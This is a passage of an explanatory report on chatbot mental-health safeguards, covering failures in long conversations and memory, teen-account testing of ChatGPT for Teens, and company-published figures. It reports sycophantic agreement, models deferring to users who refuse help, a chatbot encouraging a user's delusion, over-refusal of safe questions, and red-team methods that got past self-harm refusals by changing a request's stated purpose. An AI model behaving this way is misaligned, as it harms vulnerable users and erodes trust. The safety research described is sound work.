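Length alone doesn't seem to make models more agreeable. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gave 14 models 32,000 tokens of analytical conversation that revealed nothing about the user, and the rate of inappropriate agreement fell by an average of 1.45 percentage points. Conversation that revealed the user's personality raised the rate in 13 of the 14 models compared with technical conversation, in one case by more than 10 points. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) used two weeks of real context from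 38 people and also found that agreement tended to increase, although some models became more sycophantic even with synthetic context unrelated to the user. Long conversations are therefore probably more of a concern when users talk about themselves than when they discuss technical subjects.

### Memory between chats

When a user starts a new chat, the model no longer reads the old conversation, but the system may still store information about the user. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes a memory system that extracts notes from earlier chats and inserts the relevant ones as a list before the user's next question. The researchers measure sycophancy by counting how often a model switches to the user's mistaken view after seeing the notes, using only questions it answers correctly without any context.

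*PersistBench* (2026) identifies three kinds of stored information that can cause problems: strong beliefs, preferences tied to the user's identity, and claims of expertise. A model may echo any of them when later asked an open-ended question, even though the user is no longer pressing the point.

Jain and Park found that agreement increased most when models were given a memory profile of the user, with a 45% increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a profile raised inappropriate agreement by between 0.3 and 21 percentage points, depending on the model, before any conversation had taken place. These experiments measured agreement rather than refusals or crisis responses. They didn't test whether a model with a user's hopeless view of life in its memory will challenge that view less in the next chat, though it is reasonable to suspect so.

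### Danger spread over many messages

A classifier that scores one message at a time can miss signs of danger that are spread across several messages. For example, a student might mention poor sleep on Monday, skipped meals on Wednesday and missed classes on Friday, none of which is alarming on its own.

Human services have also made the mistake of assessing incidents separately. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a British government analysis of domestic homicide reviews. In six of the reviews, practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently if they had considered earlier assessments together. In some cases, the police had assessed only the current incident.

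Peart and colleagues tested whether chatbots do better. With three mental health support workers from London, they wrote nine scenarios in which a user asks for everyday help over 21 turns and mentions five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In one version, all five signs appear in the last message, and in the other they appear one at a time, at turns 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Two of the support workers decided what the last reply should do, which ranged from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside and dealing with the danger first. Across more than 7,400 conversations, the share of last replies that met their standard was as follows.

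| Model | All signs in the last message | Same signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

Both versions had the same length and the same everyday requests, so length can't explain the gap. The gap remained when the signs had exactly the same wording in both. The models had also received all five signs by the last turn, so a safeguard that has the whole conversation may still fail to connect them. The support workers hardly changed their expectations when the signs were spread out, although one accepted a weaker reply in one scenario.

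The method may exaggerate the gap. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded only the reply at turn 21, so a chatbot that suggested help at turn 11 but didn't repeat the suggestion could score badly. The team also ran the models with reasoning turned off and without the instructions, classifiers and memory that a consumer app may add. One researcher independently graded 80 replies and agreed closely with Claude's grades.

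An earlier experiment by Liu and colleagues, summarised by Peart and colleagues, found a similar pattern for suicide risk. Three assistants intervened appropriately in 87.5% of cases when the user's messages were combined in a single prompt, but in 50% when they were spread over a five-turn conversation. The combined prompt also told the assistants to consider all the earlier statements, so that instruction may explain part of the difference.

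Sometimes individual messages are alarming enough to be detected on their own. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words of chats between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, whom it encouraged for nearly a month in the delusion that he was saving the world. The paper reports that OpenAI's own safety tooling repeatedly flags ChatGPT's messages in that conversation. If so, the difficulty was more in acting on the problem than in detecting it.

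### When users push back or decline help

In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much a user's persistence matters. A language model played teenagers in scenarios written by clinicians, talking with 18 chatbots for up to 20 exchanges per conversation. Whenever a chatbot set a limit, the researchers copied the conversation and had the teenager accept the limit in one copy and push back in another. Because the copies shared the same history, the researchers could attribute differences between them mainly to what the teenager did next.

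Pushing back raised the failure rate by 11.9 percentage points for help with substance misuse, 11.8 for diagnosing a mental illness and 9.7 for medication advice. Instructions telling the chatbot that the user was a teenager reduced these increases but did not remove them. With those instructions, the failure rate for diagnosing a mental illness still rose by 9.9 points.

Some of the chatbots record their reasoning before they reply, and Mock and colleagues used another model to examine it. In 6% of cases, the chatbot detected a risk but decided to skip or postpone a step that the clinicians' criteria required, almost always because the teenager had refused it. This looks more like deference to the user than forgetfulness.

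These results also depend on automated grading. Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed with the majority of clinicians on 91% of judgments in a trial, but most of those judgments were about whether a criterion applied. Agreement on the quality of relevant replies was only moderate, at 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

A user's refusal of help has an even clearer effect. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, run in September 2026. The user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. In 99.7% of conversations, the first reply recommended help. After that, the chatbots' responses varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending outside help after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through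 all ten. A test of only the first reply would have rated them almost the same.

More persistence isn't obviously better. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help but asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the user changed the subject. The four Claude models rarely recommended outside help after the user refused it but asked about safety nearly every time. Suicide-prevention training recommends finding out why a person doesn't want help, but hardly any chatbot tried this. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, 2% asked about obstacles.

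More worryingly, Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots whose safeguards failed sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. In all five cases where they could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer version's safeguards failed sooner. Improvements in a chatbot's first reply may therefore not carry over to later ones.

*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2026) found that OLMo-2-32b, an open model, became less likely to invite further conversation as signs of suicide risk accumulated. Sycophancy doesn't explain this failure, which a user could easily take as rejection.

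### How small risks add up

Even without any of these causes, a long conversation gives a chatbot more opportunities to fail. Suppose the chance of failure is p at every turn and the turns are independent, meaning that what happens at one doesn't affect the others. The chance of getting through n turns without a failure is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one failure is

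1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a safeguard has an independent 1% chance of failing on each turn, the chance of at least one failure is about 39% after 50 turns and 63% after 100. If the chance per turn is 0.1%, it is about 10% after 100 turns. A safeguard that works 99% of the time in a single-turn test could fail at least once for most people who have a hundred sensitive exchanges.

Turns in real conversations are not independent, so the formula can err in either direction. If failures are concentrated in certain conversations, it overstates the number of people affected. Suppose one conversation in ten has a 10% risk at every turn and the rest have none. The average risk is still 1% per turn, but after 100 turns only about 10% of conversations have had a failure, whereas the formula gives 63%. Fewer people are affected than the formula predicts, but each is exposed to many more failures, about ten on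 average.

If the risk of failure grows during a conversation, the rate measured on the first turn understates the risk over the whole conversation. Suppose the risk per turn is 0.1% for the first ten turns, 0.2% for the next ten, and so on up to 1% for the last ten of a hundred. The chance of at least one failure is then about 42%, compared with about 10% if the risk had stayed at 0.1%. Sycophancy, earlier concessions and the fading influence of instructions would all make the risk grow as the conversation continues.

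*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 in conversations with 50 simulated patients. Each conversation ended at the first violation or after 20 turns. With a script that gradually escalated, 87.3% of conversations ended in a violation, at turn 9.21 on average. If the risk had been a constant 9.8% per turn, the same share would have ended in a violation, but at about turn 7.3 on average. The risk per turn must therefore have risen as the conversations went on, but the script also became more demanding, so length was not the only thing that changed.

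When the simulated patient adapted to each reply and exploited any weakness, the total was almost the same, at 88%, but violations came at turn 4.64 on average, so a persistent user may not need a long conversation. About half of the violations were false reassurances, such as promising that the user would definitely be fine, and far fewer involved approving of self-harm. GPT-5.2 both played the patients and judged the replies, and the models tested are no longer current.

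Most of these experiments stop at around 20 turns. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) used that limit because most of its trial conversations had converged by about turn 15. But simulated users may run out of things to say sooner than people do. Brooks's chats with ChatGPT, for example, were longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined.

### Judging the whole conversation

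Some defences require no monitoring. A company can repeat the safety instructions as the conversation grows, which helped considerably in Kalinich's therapy transcripts. ChatGPT also suggests a break during very long sessions. For ordinary tasks, Laban's team recommends starting a new chat when a conversation goes wrong. For a person at risk, however, that would remove the earlier warning signs from the model's input.

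A safeguard has to read more than the latest message to catch a pattern. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) added a separate system that looks for risk over several turns, checks its conclusion and gives the chatbot guidance on how to respond, without changing the chatbot. In synthetic conversations, the system brought decisions about when to escalate closer to clinicians' preferences. The study did not track risk across separate chats.

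Anthropic's researchers found in May 2026 that leading models reading transcripts of long interactions missed subtly dangerous actions up to 30 times more often when those actions came near the end, according to Straight Arrow's *Why some chatbots keep talking when they’ve stopped making sense*.

False alarms accumulate in the same way as failures. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand, and the errors are independent, about 9.5% of harmless 100-message conversations will contain at least one false flag. Acting only after two flags reduces this to about 0.5%, but the system would then miss someone who plainly states an intention to die only once. A sensible rule would act on one very serious message or several milder ones. Even then, the errors won't be independent for everyone. A person writing a dark story may trigger the classifier repeatedly. EshAlora, whose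 character was a captive, says that a safety flag blocked the model from reading older parts of the chat and that the app gave no warning.

A false alarm can also hurt the user. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) used a model to review whole transcripts from Ash, an AI therapy app, for suicide risk. It warned the model in the instructions that a flag is "jarring and distressing" for someone who isn't suicidal and damages trust in the therapy.

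Reading the whole conversation also reduces users' privacy, especially when it covers a long period. A system that scores one chat can discard its analysis when the chat ends, but one that looks for changes over several weeks has to keep records across chats, and a human may review serious flags. OpenAI has limited its safety summaries to acute risks of suicide, self-harm and violence, which restricts what it keeps but leaves out slower declines in a user's wellbeing. Some declines may not appear in the text at all. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points to lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people, which can worsen while every reply looks safe. Detecting these would require monitoring when and how much people use the chatbot, as well as what they write.

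## How outside testers check whether safeguards hold

Outside testers can't see a company's classifier scores or its users' conversations, so they usually test a safeguard by posing as users, sending messages that should trigger it and judging the replies. The result depends on who the testers pretend to be, which messages they send and who decides what counts as a good reply.

The Youth AI Safety Institute used this method on ChatGPT for Teens, the settings and features that OpenAI turns on for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. *ChatGPT for Teens*, the institute's assessment published on 7 October 2026, rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18, the worst of five possible ratings. The institute asked OpenAI to stop marketing the product and keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe for them. OpenAI disputes both the method and the findings.

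### Testing before and after the launch

The institute was already testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts when OpenAI announced the new version on 18 August. It ran one round of prompts between 13 July and 17 August and repeated them between 25 August and 28 September, for a total of more than 4,000 prompts, split about evenly between the rounds. Testers left most settings at their defaults, including memory, and used accounts based in the San Francisco Bay Area.

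The prompts included 390 on mental health. Before the testing, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided that 201 of these warranted a crisis resource. Testers sent all 201 from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent. They recorded what help each reply offered, and a panel of four specialists separately scored its quality. The replies to these 201 prompts changed as follows.

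| What the reply contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The widely reported finding that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals comes from the fourth row. After the launch, 74% of replies contained at least one of the three kinds of resource, so 26% contained none. The drops in referrals to hotlines and professionals can't be added to that 26%, because one reply can offer several kinds of help. If ChatGPT once named both a hotline and a psychiatrist but later named only the psychiatrist, the figure in the first row would fall while the fourth stayed the same.

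Most of the headline failure therefore predates ChatGPT for Teens, because the share of replies with no referral was already 23% in the summer. The amount of help a typical reply offered changed more.

The 26% also depends on what counts as a referral. Advice to tell a parent doesn't count, however urgent it is. If it did, at most 6% of replies after the launch would have missed a referral, compared with 77% if only a hotline counted. Excluding parents is reasonable because a parent may be part of the problem or not know what to do, but readers could easily take "missed" to mean that the chatbot offered no help.

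Chance may explain some of the changes. If each prompt counts once and the replies are independent, the standard error of a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/201 + p₂(1 − p₂)/201].

This gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points for the combined measure, so its three-point fall could easily be due to chance. The ten-point falls for hotlines and professionals are slightly more than twice their standard errors, so chance is a less likely explanation. The calculation is rough because some prompts belonged to the same conversation and the same prompts appeared in both rounds.

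The changes also varied widely between conditions. The share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% before the launch to 3% afterwards for depression, and from 64% to 32% for psychosis. For suicide and self-harm it fell from 88% to 77%, although the share offering any of the three resources stayed at 88%. For substance use, the share naming a hotline rose from 4% to 58%. Replies about eating disorders never named one, but the share offering some resource rose from 78% to 83%. A general decline would probably not produce such mixed results. OpenAI may have changed how the system handles particular subjects, but the test can't show whether it did.

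ChatGPT supplied a crisis resource for 27 of the 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, though the psychiatrists judged that none of them needed one. The institute worries that teenagers who see too many unnecessary referrals will stop reading them.

According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI said its larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the same period. This doesn't necessarily contradict the institute, because better replies on drugs or unnecessary referrals could make hotlines appear more often across all teenage conversations, even if they appeared less often in those about depression. Outsiders would need OpenAI's data to check.

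The institute acknowledges that its before-and-after design cannot separate the effect of the new teenage settings from that of any change to the underlying model between July and late September. It also did not calculate how often its reviewers agreed with each other. Its figures are fairly good evidence of the replies its accounts received in each period, but weaker evidence that the launch caused the difference.

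### Safeguards that held

ChatGPT was much better at withholding harmful content than at referring people to help. It refused every explicit request for romantic or sexual role play, both before and after the launch. It generally did not provide methods of self-harm, plans for restricting food or advice on hiding self-harm. In one sequence about an eating disorder, it identified signs of physical danger, refused to help hide the behaviour from a parent, and repeatedly urged the user to tell her mother and see a paediatrician. The clinical reviewers considered much of the crisis advice sound and, in some areas, better than before.

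The institute mostly criticized parts of the replies other than the advice itself. Before the launch, nearly all replies to prompts that warranted a referral contained a question, often one that checked the user's immediate safety, but after the launch only 13% contained a question. Replies also became about half as long, which can help someone in distress, but on the matched mental-health prompts their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth.

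ChatGPT applied some safeguards inconsistently. When a tester described signs of psychosis and then said it had been a joke, ChatGPT agreed to remove the disclosures from its memory, though it also recommended talking to an adult. In another conversation, it said it would not role-play a person threatening to harm themselves, but began the scene in the next sentence. The app also interrupted an escalating conversation about psychosis to ask which of two replies the user preferred. These individual examples show that such failures can happen, but not how often.

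### The dispute over parental alerts

For the alert test, the institute created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account before starting a conversation. Testers posed as four teenagers: a 14-year-old with suicidal thoughts, a 13-year-old who harmed herself, and a 16- and a 17-year-old with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and the testers made explicit disclosures from the first few exchanges. None of the accounts produced an alert.

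Parents' accounts received four alerts during the wider testing, which lasted weeks. Two came before the launch, from an account on which testers had run 990 prompts, 541 of which warranted a crisis resource. One arrived three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, another account produced two alerts over 450 prompts, 251 of which warranted a resource. Each arrived within an hour of the testing on its subject, in line with the one-hour target that OpenAI's head of youth and families gave in Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. None of the later conversations triggered a repeat alert.

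OpenAI mainly objects that parents can't receive alerts until about three hours after the accounts are linked. The company says "the bulk of their testing may have begun and concluded" before activation was complete. It told Marketplace that, if so, the tests would not establish whether the alerts work as designed. It also told Engadget that a technical issue may have delayed messages.

The objection is serious for accounts that testers had only just linked, because the alerts may not yet have been switched on. But the institute checked its records after hearing from OpenAI and found that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours. Tom Siegel, its executive director, said in a statement reported in KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* that several accounts past the activation period still produced no notifications. Fowler (2026), writing from inside the institute,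 says in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that the failures extended well beyond that period.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many accounts there were. If an alert has a probability q of working on each account, independently of the others, the chance that alerts fail on all n accounts is (1 − q)ⁿ. If alerts work half the time, that chance is 25% for two accounts and about 3% for five. The institute's "some" and "several" are too vague for a precise estimate, but they are still hard to reconcile with an alert system that works nearly every time, unless all the failures had a common cause such as a temporary fault.

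The delay also complicates the institute's conclusion that alerts depend on an account's history. The accounts that produced alerts had weeks of sensitive conversations, but they had also been linked for much longer. Either difference could explain why they produced alerts and the new accounts did not. A better test would link two groups of accounts on the same day, use one group only for homework and the other for repeated conversations about distress, then make the same explicit disclosure in both groups a week later.

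Even if OpenAI is right about every account, the test uncovered a three-hour delay that parents needed to know about. The company added the delay to its help page only after reviewing the institute's draft. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, the institute had confirmed with OpenAI before testing that the teenage features were fully launched. OpenAI announced eating-disorder alerts on 18 August, but they did not start until 10 September.

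In the test of age prediction, accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, although testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, in more than 160 new chats, with many hints that the user was in middle school. OpenAI told Fried that a prediction can take up to two weeks because it relies on several signals and deliberately doesn't just accept a stated age. In the meantime, it says, users get some added protection, though less than in ChatGPT for Teens. The test was therefore too short to show whether the accounts would eventually have switched, but it does show that a child who openly gives her age can spend at least a week without the full protections.

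### Who pays the testers

The Youth AI Safety Institute's website lists Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest as industry-related funders, alongside philanthropic donors. OpenAI reviewed a draft of the assessment for factual errors before publication, and the institute made the corrections it thought were warranted. OpenAI had no control over the findings, according to both the assessment and the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026).

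The funding could in principle bias the results in either direction. Support from the OpenAI Foundation might encourage leniency towards ChatGPT, but ChatGPT still received the worst possible rating. Anthropic makes a competing chatbot, Claude, which Common Sense Media has rated "moderate risk", according to Tech Policy Press. That rating may be deserved, and there is no evidence that the money affected it.

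Common Sense Media also campaigns for legislation. In January 2026 it and OpenAI announced joint support for a California ballot measure on children and AI, which Common Sense Media (2026) had written. It later sponsored Adam's Law, a California statute that OpenAI endorsed and that takes effect in July 2027. The assessment reports failures in crisis referrals, parental alerts and age assurance, all of which that law covers. An organisation that wants stricter rules has some interest in finding that products fall short, so it would help if a group with no role in the legislation repeated the tests.

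### Three earlier designs

Researchers and campaigners tested chatbots in quite different ways in 2025. Annika Schoene and Cansu Canca of Northeastern University tested whether a user who had stated a harmful intent could get past the safeguards on suicide and self-harm. They wrote one multi-step test case on suicide and one on self-harm, and tried both on six widely available models without creating a teenage character or an account history. They checked whether the models produced detailed harmful content after the stated purpose of the request changed.

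The models produced harmful content, and the researchers reported that the method carried over from one model to another. This matters because the user had already revealed the danger, so an innocent-looking first message can't explain the failure. But two test cases can't show how often safeguards fail in ordinary conversations. The companies have since replaced the models, and the newer ones might respond differently to a similar attempt.

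The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, created more elaborate characters for its August 2025 report *Fake Friend*. Its researchers posed as 13-year-olds concerned with self-harm and suicide, eating disorders, or drugs and alcohol. They then sent 60 prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's developer interface, classified the 1,200 replies themselves, and judged 53% harmful. The Associated Press reported, in a story carried by KPUG, that ChatGPT also frequently gave helpful information such as a crisis hotline, but the researchers easily got around refusals by claiming an innocent purpose.

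FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds* quotes OpenAI's reply that conversations can begin harmlessly and "shift into more sensitive territory", and that its work was ongoing. In another test that October, the watchdog group sent the same 120 prompts to GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5, and judged 43% of GPT-4o's replies and 53% of GPT-5's to be harmful. OpenAI objected that the test used the developer interface and did not reflect recent changes to ChatGPT. A model reached through that interface may lack the consumer app's age settings, alerts and other safeguards. The percentages describe replies under those conditions, and a real 13-year-old using ChatGPT could have had a safer or less safe experience.

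Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, tested chatbots without using characters. For *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), they wrote 30 questions about suicide, which 13 clinical experts sorted into five levels of risk. The researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each, producing 9,000 replies, and recorded whether the chatbot answered directly.

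ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly and never did so for the very-high-risk ones. Between those extremes, the chatbots did not reliably distinguish between levels of risk. Gemini was much less likely to answer directly, even when a question was fairly safe. Anthropic said it would review the study.

RAND's method can detect over-refusal as well as dangerous compliance, because the questions that clinicians rated include some a chatbot should be willing to answer. But a direct answer can be harmless, and an indirect one may still reveal too much. Asking each question 100 times gives a precise result for that question, but it doesn't make the 30 questions more representative of what people ask.

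### Tests of other companies' chatbots

Common Sense Media has applied its approach to several other products. *Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (September 2025) rated both the under-13 and teenage versions of Gemini "high risk" and concluded that they were essentially adult products with added safety features. The organization's assessment of Meta AI found that its safety systems regularly failed when teenagers were in crisis and missed clear signs of self-harm.

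Common Sense Media (2025) then worked with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI as sources of mental-health support. The companies had improved how their chatbots handled explicit suicide and self-harm content, but all four consistently failed to recognise and respond properly to other conditions. Their replies in brief exchanges were often appropriate but seemed scripted, and the full assessment (Common Sense Media, 2025) found that performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations. This agrees with the experiments on long conversations by Peart and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues, although Common Sense Media's tests were less controlled.

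Common Sense Media (2026) reported in January 2026 that xAI's Grok was poor at identifying users under 18 and often produced sexual and violent material. Four months later, it published a test of five AI therapy apps, with more than 3,100 exchanges covering 13 clinical and developmental conditions. According to *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026), one of the most popular apps was an unacceptable risk, but the testers also found a safer design.

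In the institute's tests of therapy apps made for teenagers, explicit disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. Such a service is therefore feasible, at least for a small specialist company. This is a strong argument for faster alerts from ChatGPT, but the same arrangement might not work at its size. ChatGPT has far more users, and a false alarm rate that a small app can manage might overwhelm its human reviewers.

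The ratings are less useful for ranking companies, because the organisation tested the products months apart and with different prompts. It also bases its overall rating on how severe and how likely each harm would be, not on an average of scores. Nepal and colleagues compared 17 chatbots using the same scripts in a single month. Their comparison is better suited to finding differences between companies, though it covers a much narrower range of behaviour.

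### What a test can establish

A single documented reply can refute a claim that a safeguard always works, and it may help a state attorney general who alleges that the safeguard is easy to circumvent. Working out how often people encounter the same failure requires much more information, including how many people send similar messages and how their conversations develop.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) puts this at about 1.2 million people. The institute's 26% rate of missed referrals can't be applied to that number, because OpenAI's estimate covers users of all ages and one kind of danger. The 26% comes from 201 prompts about several conditions, sent by testers posing as 13-year-olds. A sample of real conversations,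 reviewed with proper privacy protections, could provide the rate of missed referrals among these users. The institute has asked OpenAI for data that would let independent evaluators build better assessments.

Scripted characters disclose the same things each time, so testers can compare products and rule out vague wording as the reason for a failure. The characters in the alert test were deliberately explicit, so if the system missed them after activation, it would probably miss a teenager who only hinted at a problem. Catching them would be weaker evidence that the system works for real teenagers, who may write in slang, leave after an unhelpful reply or return to the subject over several months.

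The wider crisis test was artificial in a more unusual way. One account sent 990 prompts covering 13 clinical conditions over several weeks, with memory switched on. Few real teenagers would have such a history, and earlier prompts may have influenced later replies. The account used after the launch had sent fewer prompts. Starting a fresh account for each condition would reduce this problem, but it would also remove the history that the system may need in order to recognise danger. Testers should probably use both methods and report the results separately.

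Products also change faster than testers can publish. The institute warns that its 2025 and 2026 ratings of ChatGPT don't directly measure improvement or decline, because both the product and the tests changed. To compare versions, testers need to keep some prompts fixed, run them on old and new models at the same time where possible, and repeat them enough to separate a real change from random variation. They also need new prompts that the company hasn't seen, since it could train a model to do well on a published set without making it safer on other prompts.

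Testers must also decide what counts as a harmful reply. The institute had psychiatrists identify the prompts that needed a referral before anyone saw the replies, which prevents reviewers from changing the standard to suit the result. The institute also chose the pass threshold. It required a success rate of 95% for the most severe harms, while Siegel said in Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026) that referrals should happen in 100% of cases. With a threshold of 85%, the 88% result for suicide and self-harm would have passed, even though 12% of those replies contained no referral.

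Jonathan Zittrain (2026), faculty director at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, says the methods and institutions for evaluating AI are "still catching up" with the technology. (Common Sense Media funds the centre's new research on young people and AI.) Better methods could settle the argument over alerts fairly quickly, because both sides agree that an alert should arrive, but not the one over Study Hours, a setting that lets parents choose when new chats start in a tutoring mode. Testers found that a teenager could easily leave that mode and get complete homework answers, which the institute counts as a failure. OpenAI told Fried that it had intended this, after consulting education experts and teenagers.

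## What companies have changed and what their own figures show

OpenAI can measure its safeguards directly, which outside testers cannot do. Since September 2025 it has announced several changes and published figures on how well some of them work. Some of these figures draw on real conversations, but OpenAI chose what to count and how to grade it.

### OpenAI's changes and the failures they address

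Within weeks of acknowledging that its safeguards could weaken in long chats, OpenAI announced a 120-day plan. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), more than 90 physicians in 30 countries would advise on it. Part of the plan was to transfer conversations with distressed users to reasoning models, which are meant to help when a faster model misses the context or complies under pressure. A router does this in real time, according to OpenAI, but only if the system detects the distress, so it helps less when someone reveals it gradually.

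Parental controls followed in late September 2025. They address cases where a teenager is in danger and no adult knows. A parent who links their account to their teenager's can change some settings, block use during chosen hours and receive alerts. The controls have no effect if the accounts aren't linked.

On 3 October OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to improve its replies in conversations about psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI had written detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to good and bad chatbot behaviour in these conversations. It says more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped by writing ideal answers, analysing and rating replies, and giving general advice. The updated model is meant to notice indirect signs of suicide risk, avoid confirming delusions and support the user's relationships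 with other people.

In January 2026, OpenAI introduced age prediction to identify teenagers who register as adults. In outside tests, the system had taken no action after a week.

In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users were very attached to the model, and OpenAI had withdrawn an update to it the year before because it was too flattering. People who chose GPT-4o didn't benefit from the better training in newer models unless ChatGPT's router switched them to one. Removing it was a blunt measure that applied to every user, but it didn't depend on a classifier to identify those at risk.

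OpenAI added two more safeguards in May. On 7 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Rolls Out ‘Trusted Contact’ Feature as Safety Measure* (2026), it introduced Trusted Contact, which gives adults something like the parental alert. A week later it announced safety summaries, which are meant to keep earlier warning signs from being lost when a user starts a new chat.

ChatGPT for Teens, launched on 18 August 2026, combines many of these measures. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* reported that the worldwide rollout would take about two weeks. Much of the product is for schoolwork. Study Mode uses questions to guide a student through a problem, and a reminder appears when a teenager seems to be looking for a shortcut.

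The launch also tightened the rules on emotional reliance. OpenAI had already barred romantic role play with teenagers, and its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the chatbot should now also avoid using romantic language, encouraging dependence, or implying that it has feelings or consciousness. The chatbot also reminds teenagers to take breaks and warns them against uploading private images. These rules could prevent harm that a crisis referral would come too late to stop, but the announcement gives no figures on how well the chatbot follows them.

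### Limits at other companies

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, went further than OpenAI. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats with its characters from 25 November, and it limited them to two hours a day in the meantime. For the users it covers, the ban removes the risk that safeguards will weaken over a long chat. But it also makes the age check much more important, because a teenager who passes as an adult gets the full product.

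Meta said in October 2025 that parents would be able to turn off teenagers' private chats with its AI characters. In January 2026 it decided to suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready, while keeping its general assistant available to them. Google lets parents of children under 13 manage access to Gemini through Family Link, its parental-control service.

Anthropic requires users of Claude to be at least 18. In December 2025 it described a classifier that looks for signs of suicide or self-harm risk and displays a banner with sources of help. It also reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages involving such a risk but in only 86% of multi-turn scenarios. Publishing only the first figure would have made the model's performance look much better. The two tests used different material, so conversation length may not explain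 the whole gap.

These companies disagree about whether teenagers should have access to their chatbots. Character.AI and Meta have treated companion-style chat as the main danger, while OpenAI and Google offer teenagers a general chatbot with restrictions. A general chatbot can help with homework and may be the only place where a teenager mentions a problem, but it also has to handle whatever the teenager brings up.

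### What OpenAI counted in October 2025

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often sensitive conversations occur and how much its new model had improved. The percentages are easy to confuse because they use different denominators and comparisons.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
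| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated score of the August model | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Automated score of the October model | 92% | 91% | 97% |

For suicide, the user figure counts people whose conversations contain explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. One person can appear in more than one column. OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially, because what they measure is so rare that even a small detection error matters.

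Psychiatrists and psychologists graded more than 1,800 replies for the comparison with GPT-4o. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If two reviewers each approved 70% of replies at random, they would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The clinicians therefore seem to have done better than chance, but they still disagreed on about one reply in four.

A language model graded the replies for the automated scores. OpenAI's main announcement describes these scores as the share of replies that complied with desired behaviour. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the same scores for mental health and emotional reliance, but says they measure whether the model avoided producing anything that OpenAI's policies disallow. (A system card is a company's report on a model's safety tests.) These standards differ because a reply with nothing forbidden in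 it may still offer no help, so the announcement's looser description could lead readers to expect more than the test measured.

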